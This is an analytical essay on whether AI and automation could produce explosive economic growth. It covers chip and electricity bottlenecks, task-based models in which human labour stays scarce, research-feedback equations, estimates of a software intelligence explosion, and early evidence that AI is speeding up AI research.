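AI companies today are short of inputs whose supply is slow to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, cannot meet demand. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In *AI hands foundries pricing power*, Chen (2026) also expected a prolonged shortage of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors together. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that capacity for packaging and for TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes was still short in September.

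TSMC has responded to demand for chips by building more fabs. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, calls its plans for new capacity unprecedented. Landowners facing the same demand could only have raised rents, because the supply of land is fixed.

Electricity follows a similar pattern. The insurance broker Howden found that power supplied to American data centres has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2 percent a year (reported in Arshad 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Data centres took about 5 percent of that capacity in 2025. If both rates continued, they would take 20 percent by 2034 and all of it about ten years later, so one of the rates has to change.

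The 2 percent figure reflects how much capacity utilities chose to add when demand was nearly flat, and they might be able to build much faster. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told *Fortune* that utilities "got out of practice" at building after about 25 years of little growth. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) says that the United States has the electricity but struggles to deliver it where data centres need it, so generating enough power is not the main difficulty. New transmission lines and grid connections can take years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

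So far, this has delayed projects but not stopped the expansion. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of data centre projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules, Arshad reports. Electricity use by data centres nevertheless surged in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's news release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). Some technology companies are building their own power plants.

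These figures are a poor guide to the maximum rate at which supply could grow. At 19 percent a year, the power supplied to data centres doubles in four years, whereas everything in Binder's automated economy doubles in one or two. A lack of skilled workers causes part of the present delay. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists it alongside equipment shortages and local opposition. Capable robots could relieve the shortages of workers and equipment.

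Local opposition could limit the land available for development. In November 2026, American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. While a town refuses permission, developers can't build on its land at any price. If enough places refused, the land open to new factories and power lines could run out long before the habitable land did.

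## Human labour as the factor that stays scarce

The estimates of how far land, energy and minerals could stretch assume that machines do all the work. If some essential tasks still need people, labour remains a fixed factor and could limit output long before sunlight or copper runs short.

### A ceiling on output

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled partial automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production requires many tasks. Making cars, for example, requires design, welding, transport and sales, and extra welding can't make up for a lack of engines. Machines can do a share b of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The parameter σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is below 1, so the tasks are complements.

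Suppose that all tasks matter equally, and that a machine gets as much done in a year as a worker. If K machines spread evenly over their tasks and L workers over theirs, output is

Y = [ b × (K/b)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b) × (L/(1−b))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. The machines' term therefore shrinks to zero as their number grows, and output approaches

Y_max = L / (1−b)^(1/(1−σ))

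If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, there are 100 workers, and machines can do half the tasks, then output is 200 with 100 machines, 364 with 1,000, and 396 with 10,000. Output stays below 400 however many machines are added.

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same workers would produce without machines.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
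|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

At 90 percent automation, all workers move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. This alone explains the σ = 0 column. Binder uses the same reasoning to estimate that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20. When σ is above zero, firms can also substitute plentiful machine work for some of the scarce human work. At σ = 0.5, this raises output another tenfold.

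These figures assume that workers can switch tasks. If nobody could, automating 90 percent of tasks at σ = 0.5 would raise output 10-fold instead of 100-fold.

### Growth depends on how fast the remaining tasks disappear

Once machines are plentiful, output can grow only as fast as its ceiling rises. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises at a rate of x/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, the ceiling quadruples each time the human share of tasks halves, so cutting that share from 2 percent to 1 raises the ceiling by the same factor as cutting it from 20 percent to 10.

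For the ceiling on output to rise by 30 percent a year, the human share of tasks would have to halve every 5.3 years at σ = 0.5, or every 3.8 years at σ = 0.3. If automation stopped at 99 percent of tasks, growth would eventually stop unless people kept getting better at the remaining 1 percent.

Labour can nevertheless stop being scarce before machines can do everything, as Korinek and Suh show with a model of this kind. In an economy with 100 workers and 900 machines, where machines can do 80 percent of tasks, dividing each group by its share of tasks gives 1,125 for machines (900/0.8) and 500 for people (100/0.2). Human work is scarce, so a worker earns more than a machine. If machines could do 90 percent of tasks, both figures would be 1,000, and labour would no longer be scarce.

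If machines can do 95 percent of tasks, keeping people on the other 5 percent would give each human task 2,000 units of work and each machine task only 947. Moving some people onto tasks that machines can also do raises output, until every task gets 1,000 units. A worker then adds as much as a machine, and output is K + L, as in an economy where the two are perfect substitutes. This happens once b, the share of tasks machines can do, reaches K/(K+L), which is 90 percent here.

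Beyond that point the economy grows like an AK economy, even though people still do some tasks that machines cannot. But if the number of machines rises tenfold, to 9,000, the threshold rises to 98.9 percent and labour is scarce again. For labour to stay plentiful, the human share of tasks has to shrink about as fast as the number of machines grows. At the 18 percent growth of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would have to fall by about 15 percent a year.

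### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly the share of tasks done by humans has fallen. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has needed for the past century and to judge how much of each task machines did at a given date. On this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the human share shrank by 1.7 percent a year.

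With their preferred σ of 0.3, the formula x/(1−σ) turns 1.7 percent into 2.4 percent a year. The effectiveness of labour rose by 2.3 percent a year over the same period, so concentrating people on fewer tasks can account for all of that rise, and people seem to have become hardly any better at the tasks they kept.

Replacing a worker does not raise productivity much on the day it happens. Firms switch when a machine becomes just as cheap as the person, so at first they save almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people mostly do not. Jones and Tonetti express this as

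g_A = (improvement common to all tasks) + (capital's income share) × (machines' lead over workers)

where the lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For private business, the common improvement is −0.1 percent a year, capital's share is 0.35 and machines' lead is 3.6 percentage points. Together they give the observed technology growth of about 1.2 percent.

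Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as they did after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. Technology growth would have been 87 percent lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have held output back. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

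The result is sensitive to both main inputs. The loss is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that technology went backwards. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines' lead over workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the explanation largely fails. The evidence that tasks are complements is firmer. Computing power has become vastly more abundant, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent.

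The table uses these estimates to apply the ceiling to the present economy. It starts from 81 percent automation and a labour share of 58 percent, and assumes that machines are unlimited and that workers can switch tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output relative to today, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (2023) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 25 |
| 99% | 85 | 620 |

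Without further automation, even unlimited machines would raise output by only 30 to 70 percent. If 99 percent of tasks were automated, output could grow at least 85-fold, enough for almost 17 years of growth at 30 percent a year. Growth would slow before output reached that limit, but the economy could still grow very fast for a period while humans did a small share of the work.

### Automating all cognitive work

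Jones uses the same reasoning to argue that AI's large gains will come late. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In an example from his 2026 article, cited by Conversable Economist, software that cost nothing would add little to output because software makes up only about 2 percent of the economy.

If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

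(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 and s = 0.02, the gain is 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also apply the same calculation to cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and therefore a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive machines in every cognitive task would make the economy only about 19 percent richer.

The 19 percent gain assumes that nothing else changes, so the displaced cognitive workers stay idle. If they all moved to physical work, the supply of physical labour would double and the gain would be 48 percent. If the economy also accumulated unlimited physical capital, output would be 3.2 times as high. Retraining cognitive workers for physical jobs would take years, so 19 percent may be a fair guide to the short run. Even the largest of these gains would happen only once, and the economy would need to automate physical work for growth to continue.

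### Projections of a slow acceleration

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model: automation makes the economy richer, a richer economy pays for more research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. They run the model with two sets of assumptions.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with a constant growth rate, or 15 percent higher in the updated results Jones presented in May 2026.

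If machines in every industry instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the updated results it reaches 13 percent. If machines can eventually do every task, output in the model becomes infinite before 2060, so the model must fail by then.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the private-business case, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so steady growth over the next few decades would be little evidence of which one was coming.

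Growth on the slow path is also modest only in the first century. In the very long run it rises toward 19 percent a year, assuming population grows by 1 percent a year. That figure depends on a feedback strength of 0.95, and at 1 growth would explode. The long-run rate would be 9 percent at a strength of 0.90 and 49 percent at 0.98. Historical data are not good enough to estimate the feedback strength that precisely.

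Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work. The author expects this around 2030, while the slower projection implies the 2040s or later. The post also points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much recent progress in AI.

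Jones and Tonetti's model supports this diagnosis, because it also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. Their slow projection assumes that automation continues at its past pace. This is a reason to doubt that AGI and capable robots will come soon, but it does not contradict the claim that growth would speed up if they did.

### Work that growth does not need

The task model treats every task as essential, but Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work from "supplementary" work. Work is a bottleneck if, for output to grow without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of an extra hour of it must also grow without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without the work becoming ever more valuable. Hospitality, crafts and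 perhaps academic economics might be supplementary.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work, given enough computing power and, for physical tasks, enough machines and energy. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people because machines have more valuable things to do. Output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H) + N

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace the people who work alongside AI, and N is the value of supplementary work. Since H and N stay bounded, output in the long run grows as fast as Q. Labour's share of income falls to zero, even if many people keep their jobs.

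Human-only work therefore need not slow growth if it is supplementary, meaning that the value of an extra hour levels off however rich people become. Fixed work doesn't meet this condition under a Cobb-Douglas production function, or any other with a constant, finite elasticity of substitution. The value of an extra hour then rises without limit as output grows, which makes the work a bottleneck. Live music may not meet the condition either, since musicians' pay has risen along with other incomes even though a string quartet takes as long to play as it ever did.

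Restrepo's result assumes that machines can do every essential task, so it also doesn't rebut the view that some essential task will always be beyond them. If even one bottleneck task still needed human labour and had few substitutes, the ceiling would apply again.

Labour could also stay scarce for some time after AGI arrives, because there may be too few chips to replace it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21, which would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion people would take at least 80,000 times as much computing power, or about 16 doublings. The gap could be much smaller, because the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023 and AI may need far less computation than a brain for many jobs. While the gap lasted, firms would automate gradually,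 starting with the work that takes the least computation.

### Why some tasks might stay human

The effect of a human-only task on growth depends on where in the economy it is. Rebelo showed that growth can continue if a core of capital goods can reproduce itself without fixed factors. Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people will probably do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and calming a patient with dementia at night. Of these, only the rewiring resembles work needed to build more machines.

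Physical skill is therefore the most serious of the possible obstacles, since mining, construction and equipment repair are all in the core. Machines have tended to do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks people find easy, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. Evolution refined walking and grasping over millions of years but did not select for skill at algebra. Progress on physical tasks can also be slow. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since they raced across a desert in 2005. Bayesian Investor replies that robots can now learn general skills, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

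Coordination is a less obvious obstacle. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, that AI will transform the economy only when it passes thresholds in both competence and coordination. Competence is skill at individual tasks such as coding, and coordination is the ability of many AI agents to work together. According to Imas, most benchmarks do not yet measure coordination, which may help explain why AI has improved so much while the wider economy has changed so little.

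In the task model, AI agents could outperform people at every separate skill and still leave people to divide up the work, check it and settle conflicts, duties that would then make up the remaining human share. If AI became good at these too, the effect could be large. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when organising one more activity internally costs more than buying it from someone else. Imas and his co-authors think that sufficiently cooperative AI could remove this limit on firm size.

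Laws might require a person even where a machine would do just as well, for instance to approve a mine or inspect a power station. How much such a law would slow growth depends on how often it requires a person. Requiring one human signature for each factory design would barely slow an economy that builds thousands of identical factories, whereas requiring a person to inspect every robot would cap the number of robots. If inspections took 1 percent of working hours today and everyone became an inspector, output could grow a hundredfold before the rule limited it. Governments could also remove this limit by changing the law, which they couldn't do if the limit came from a skill that machines lacked.

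Finally, people may prefer to deal with other people. Restrepo doubts this preference would survive if the alternative were good enough, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. The argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for sport or theatre, where audiences pay partly to see a human perform. Such services are almost entirely consumption, so a shortage of them would not stop factories from multiplying, although it could hold down measured growth if people spent much of their income on them.

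## Automated research and accelerating technology

In most of the examples so far, technology improves by 1.33 percent a year regardless of what else happens in the economy. But technology comes from research, which AGI could also do. If firms can add machines to laboratories as easily as to factories, a growing economy could keep expanding its research, and technology might improve faster and faster.

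### The research equation

Growth economists commonly describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ

R is the research input, for example the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve technology twice as fast. The usual assumption is that λ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of the technology level cuts the proportional progress made by the same researchers to an eighth of what it was.

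Technology improves at a steady rate when growth in research input just makes up for the rising difficulty, so that λ × g_R = β × g_A. Rearranging gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 1/3 for the whole economy, based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. At that value, research input has to grow by 4 percent a year to keep technology improving by 1.33 percent a year. Bloom and his co-authors calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

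If the number of researchers stopped growing, technological progress would slow. With λ = 1, β = 3 and an initial growth rate of 1.33 percent, technology would take 175 years to double and another 1,400 to double again. Rich countries have avoided this partly by moving a larger share of their people into research. That share cannot rise forever, so in the long run human research can grow only as fast as the population.

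### If machines do only the research

Suppose AI takes over research while production still depends on people. Machines and workers are complements, and population is constant, so output rises only as technology makes workers more effective. Output is then proportional to A. Capital grows along with output, and if a constant share of capital does research, R is proportional to A as well. Substituting A for R gives

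g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Technology accelerates if λ is greater than β. In that case, each advance makes possible more than enough extra research to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. The growth rate then rises with the level of technology, and growth is hyperbolic.

The economy-wide estimate of 1/3 is far below this threshold. With λ = 1 and β = 3, automating research shortens the first doubling of technology from 175 years to 112, but the second takes 450, so progress still slows down. (If production were Cobb-Douglas with a capital exponent of 1/3, extra capital would help more and the threshold would fall to 2/3, which is still above the estimate.) When population grows, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

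The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The figures Restrepo cites imply far fewer brains, because they use a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and an older count of chips. The computing power of these Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that continued, their computing power would rise a thousandfold in a little over eight years.

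With returns to research of 1/3, a thousandfold increase in research input would let technology improve tenfold before its growth rate fell back to where it started. The inventions made during that period might include machines that can do the work other than research. Trammell and Korinek therefore think the boom may be permanent, though it would be temporary if research remained the only work automated.

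### If machines do production too

When machines also do the production work, output is proportional to A × K^α, where 1−α is the share of land or any other fixed factor. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so K is proportional to A × K^α, which simplifies to

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

This is Solow's multiplier again. If land's share is 5 percent, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to 20 percent more capital. Using this capital as the research input gives

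g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

The exponent is positive, and growth is therefore hyperbolic, if λ/β > 1−α. The returns to research (λ/β) now only have to exceed the fixed factor's share (1−α), rather than 1.

| Machines do | Technology accelerates if | With λ/β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | λ/β > 1 | No |
| Research and production, with a fixed factor | λ/β > 1−α | Yes, if the fixed factor's share is below 1/3 |
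| Research and production, with no fixed factor | λ/β > 0 | Yes |

In the middle row, the economy easily meets the condition for accelerating growth as long as natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If resources and machines are complements, the resource share rises as the economy grows, and growth stops accelerating when the share reaches a third. Output could expand many times over before then.

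The condition determines whether growth rises or falls but not how quickly, because capital takes decades to catch up with technology. The next table uses the same economy as before, which invests 30 percent of its output, loses 10 percent of its machines each year and starts with 0.5 units of output per machine. Land's share is 5 percent, λ is 1, β is 3, and research input grows at the same rate as the capital stock. The last column repeats the earlier case, in which technology always improves by 1.33 percent a year.

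| Year | Technology growth | Output growth | Output growth with steady technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 6% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 11% | 9% |
| 40 | 5% | 25% | 12% |
| 50 | 12% | 57% | 14% |

Automated research makes little difference for the first 20 years. After about 60 years, the model's output becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then, and probably much sooner. Output passes 100 times its initial level in year 39, when it would be growing 24 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu are confident that energy and land leave room for about that much expansion, but not confident that they leave room for more.

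The timing also depends on λ and β separately. Halving both would leave their ratio unchanged, but research would respond half as strongly to extra capital and the take-off would come later. Historical data do not settle the separate values, because Bloom and his co-authors could estimate only the ratio.

### Returns in chips and software

An average for the whole economy may understate the returns in the fields that matter most for AI. The table combines estimates that Trammell and Korinek discuss with estimates of returns to software research from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Ranges are in brackets.

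| Field | Returns to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 0.6 |
| Computer chips | 5 |
| Chess software | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) |
| Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| Cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) |

The adjustment in the second row comes from 2024 work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu. As a larger share of the population has gone into research, the average researcher has become less able, so counting researchers overstates how much research input has grown. AI companies would not face this decline, since they could run any number of copies of their best model.

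The figure for chips is high because their efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the number of researchers in the industry grew only a fifth as fast. The estimate may be too high because it leaves out advances in optics, chemistry and other fields that also helped chipmakers.

Software is a special case because better software can increase research input without any new hardware. If a new algorithm lets AI run on half as many chips, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers. This loop doesn't involve production or the stock of chips, so it sustains itself only if the returns to software research exceed 1. If it does, researchers call the result a *software intelligence explosion*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the returns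 above 1. Most of the central estimates in the table are also above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below 1.

These estimates may also credit researchers with progress that came from elsewhere. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with each year's published methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, while better models reduced it only 3.7-fold, an efficiency gain of about 24 percent a year. If AI systems can select and write good training data themselves, this progress can continue inside a data centre. If the data have to come from people doing their jobs, the pace of the rest of the economy could limit research. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that an automated laboratory might eventually need more information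 from real-world activity rather than more computing power.

### Loops that reinforce each other

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three ways AI could speed up AI research, which are improving software, designing better chips and helping to produce more chips. It puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments. The order makes sense because a loop that includes production benefits from growing capital as well as better ideas. That loop is also slower because it requires building factories.

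The software and chip loops can sustain themselves together even if neither could alone. Suppose that doubling research effort raises the efficiency of software by 0.8 doublings and that of chips by 0.5. Each gain is less than one doubling, too little to sustain its own loop. But both gains increase the number of AI researchers, so once the new chips are in place, research effort has risen by 1.3 doublings, which is more than enough to sustain the next round.

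Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these technological and economic effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

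Six years is much shorter than the 60 in the earlier example, mainly because AI software already improves far faster than 1.33 percent a year. The simulation is deliberately simple and extends recent AI trends, so the six-year figure is less reliable than the finding that a little automation outside software can matter. Davidson and his co-authors also find that tasks only people can do don't prevent the explosion, as long as AI takes over the others quickly enough.

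### Better researchers or more of them

The research equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible and instead uses the task model from the previous section, treating AI research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay constant, while better AI raises both *capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of work each chip gets done on those tasks.

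A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. With efficiency alone, AI researchers multiply but then wait for people to do the remaining tasks. With capability alone, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing. The two conditions are

(growth of efficiency) / g_R > 1

(rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks) / ((1−σ) × g_R) > 1

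The second compares research effort with the ceiling that human work puts on output, as in the previous section.

For the first condition, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which multiplies it by about 2.5 each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grow at a rate of 0.86 a year. The ratio of the two rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so the second condition needs an indirect measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software rather than more computing. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work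 it could not do before. With σ at 0.61, the ratio comes to 3.45.

The 60 percent figure is doubtful because METR's 96 timed tasks may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory. But even with Tadepalli's lowest plausible value for the spread of task lengths, the ratio would be about 1.4 if nothing else changed. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, efficiency passes in 56 percent of cases, capability in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. The 49 percent figure depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

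Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. The price of running AI at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. A study that re-created older models found a gain of only 9 percent a year when it excluded changes that help mainly at larger scale. If that figure were right, the ratio for efficiency would be about 0.1 and the feedback loop would quickly fade.

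Tadepalli's model may overstate growth because it leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which could run short even if there were plenty of AI researchers. It may also understate growth because it excludes the case most proponents of an explosion have in mind, in which AI takes over every task.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Unlike a second factory, a second laboratory adds nothing if it repeats the first one's experiments, so more researchers help only if they can find different things to do at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the research equation leaves out this limit. The equation implies that, as long as λ is above zero, enough engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. In practice, engineers have to identify a possible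 improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. If a project needs ten month-long tests, each of which depends on the one before, it takes at least ten months however many researchers work on it.

Trammell adds a second input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Examples include a good simulator of a production line, which allows many tests at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools, then determines the pace of research.

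After research is automated, growth depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conditions for hyperbolic growth apply. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential progress, automation might raise the growth rate of technology without making it rise indefinitely.

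AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and it can read their code and results without years of training. Faster chips would also shorten each experiment. Trammell accepts that these advantages could bring a large one-time gain, but points out that the number of researchers who can usefully work at any one time is still finite. Hardly anyone has measured how fast that number rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and observing when extra agents begin to duplicate work.

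This objection weakens the case for hyperbolic growth much more than the case for rapid growth in general. Suppose the need to run experiments in sequence limits technology growth to 4 percent a year forever. If machines do all production and no fixed factor remains, the growth rate of output still keeps rising, as in the AK economy. If land's share is 5 percent, growth tends towards 80 percent a year. Slow experiments would therefore matter most if AI automated research but not physical work.

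### Who would pay for the research?

Private companies do research to earn profits, and those profits last only until a competitor finds something better. An invention that costs $100 million and earns $50 million a year has to stay ahead for at least two years to recover its cost. If a better one appears every six months, it has to earn $200 million a year. This limits progress in some growth models, because nobody would pay to develop innovations if they were replaced too quickly. Trammell and Korinek note that such models can treat machines as the only research input without predicting explosive growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones construct a case in which automating part of the research process slows growth, because it shortens the time for which an inventor can profit from the other part.

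Automation also makes inventions cheaper, and a larger economy offers more profit in each month that an invention leads the market. Governments can pay for research that companies would not. A company that owns a series of inventions also loses less when one replaces another. Trammell mentions that AI researchers, unlike human ones, would presumably not leave to found competing firms, and that some growth models imply a large gain from this. Profits might still not keep pace with an ever faster stream of inventions, but these factors make it unlikely that research would stop accelerating as soon as machines could do it.

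### Running out of discoveries

The number of useful technologies may be finite. Physics limits how efficient an engine can be, and a factory needs some minimum amount of material. Trammell and Korinek note that if the number is finite, β must eventually rise without limit and technical progress must end. Output could then keep growing only if no fixed factor remained.

A limit of this kind rules out infinite growth, but it matters little for the next few decades unless it is close. Some industries may be close to theirs. For example, an electric motor that already turns 95 percent of its energy into motion has little efficiency left to gain. The amount of capital that an economy needs to reproduce itself seems much further from any physical limit, judging by Binder's comparison of solar panels with thin plastic film.

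### The critique of increasing returns

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, responds to Davidson's 2021 report and to Erdil and Besiroglu. It argues that their forecasts follow almost automatically from assuming that AI removes labour from the production function. AK models need α to equal exactly 1, and any lower value brings diminishing returns.

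That is true when technology is constant, but research feedback removes the need for such precision. With returns to research of 0.32, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth accelerates for any α above 0.68. The essay acknowledges this result but questions whether returns would stay at 0.32. That figure describes an economy in which the number of human researchers grew slowly, and the essay expects returns to fall towards zero if AI researchers multiplied without a major technological breakthrough.

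This is a fair objection to any extrapolation so far beyond past experience. But the estimate already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so a decline in returns would have to come from something else, such as the limits on parallel research. The decline would also have to be large. If land's share is 5 percent, returns would need to fall from about a third to below a twentieth before technology stopped accelerating.

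The essay's other main point is that increasing returns in one industry may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that invests its revenue in better ovens may enjoy increasing returns for a while, but eventually people have had enough pizza and turn to hamburgers, which need different inventions. If a growing economy spreads its research over more and more products, so that each gets no more research than before, technology would improve no faster as the economy grows, which would weaken the feedback from output to technology.

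The size of this effect depends on whether inventions are useful outside their own industry. Better ovens don't help make hamburgers, but better AI software can help design both kinds of kitchen. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model sectors separately for this reason, and in their model, links between sectors allow modest automation elsewhere to reinforce progress in software. The essay predicts that AI will speed up science and that the effect on growth "could be quite dramatic". It expresses doubt only about whether growth could stay at 30 percent a year.

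### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A one-time improvement in researchers' productivity raises the pace of progress for a while, but the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each generation of AI to add more to research than the one before. The two are hard to tell apart in a short run of data, partly because companies are also spending more on computing.

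AI clearly helps individual researchers. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Code is only one part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much progress. But Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's individual researchers.

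The most striking sign of acceleration is in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

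AI-assisted research could explain the change, but so could a backlog of ordinary progress. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power could have taken effect within a few months. If gw is right, the rapid improvement should end when the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop would keep it going. Less than a year of data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

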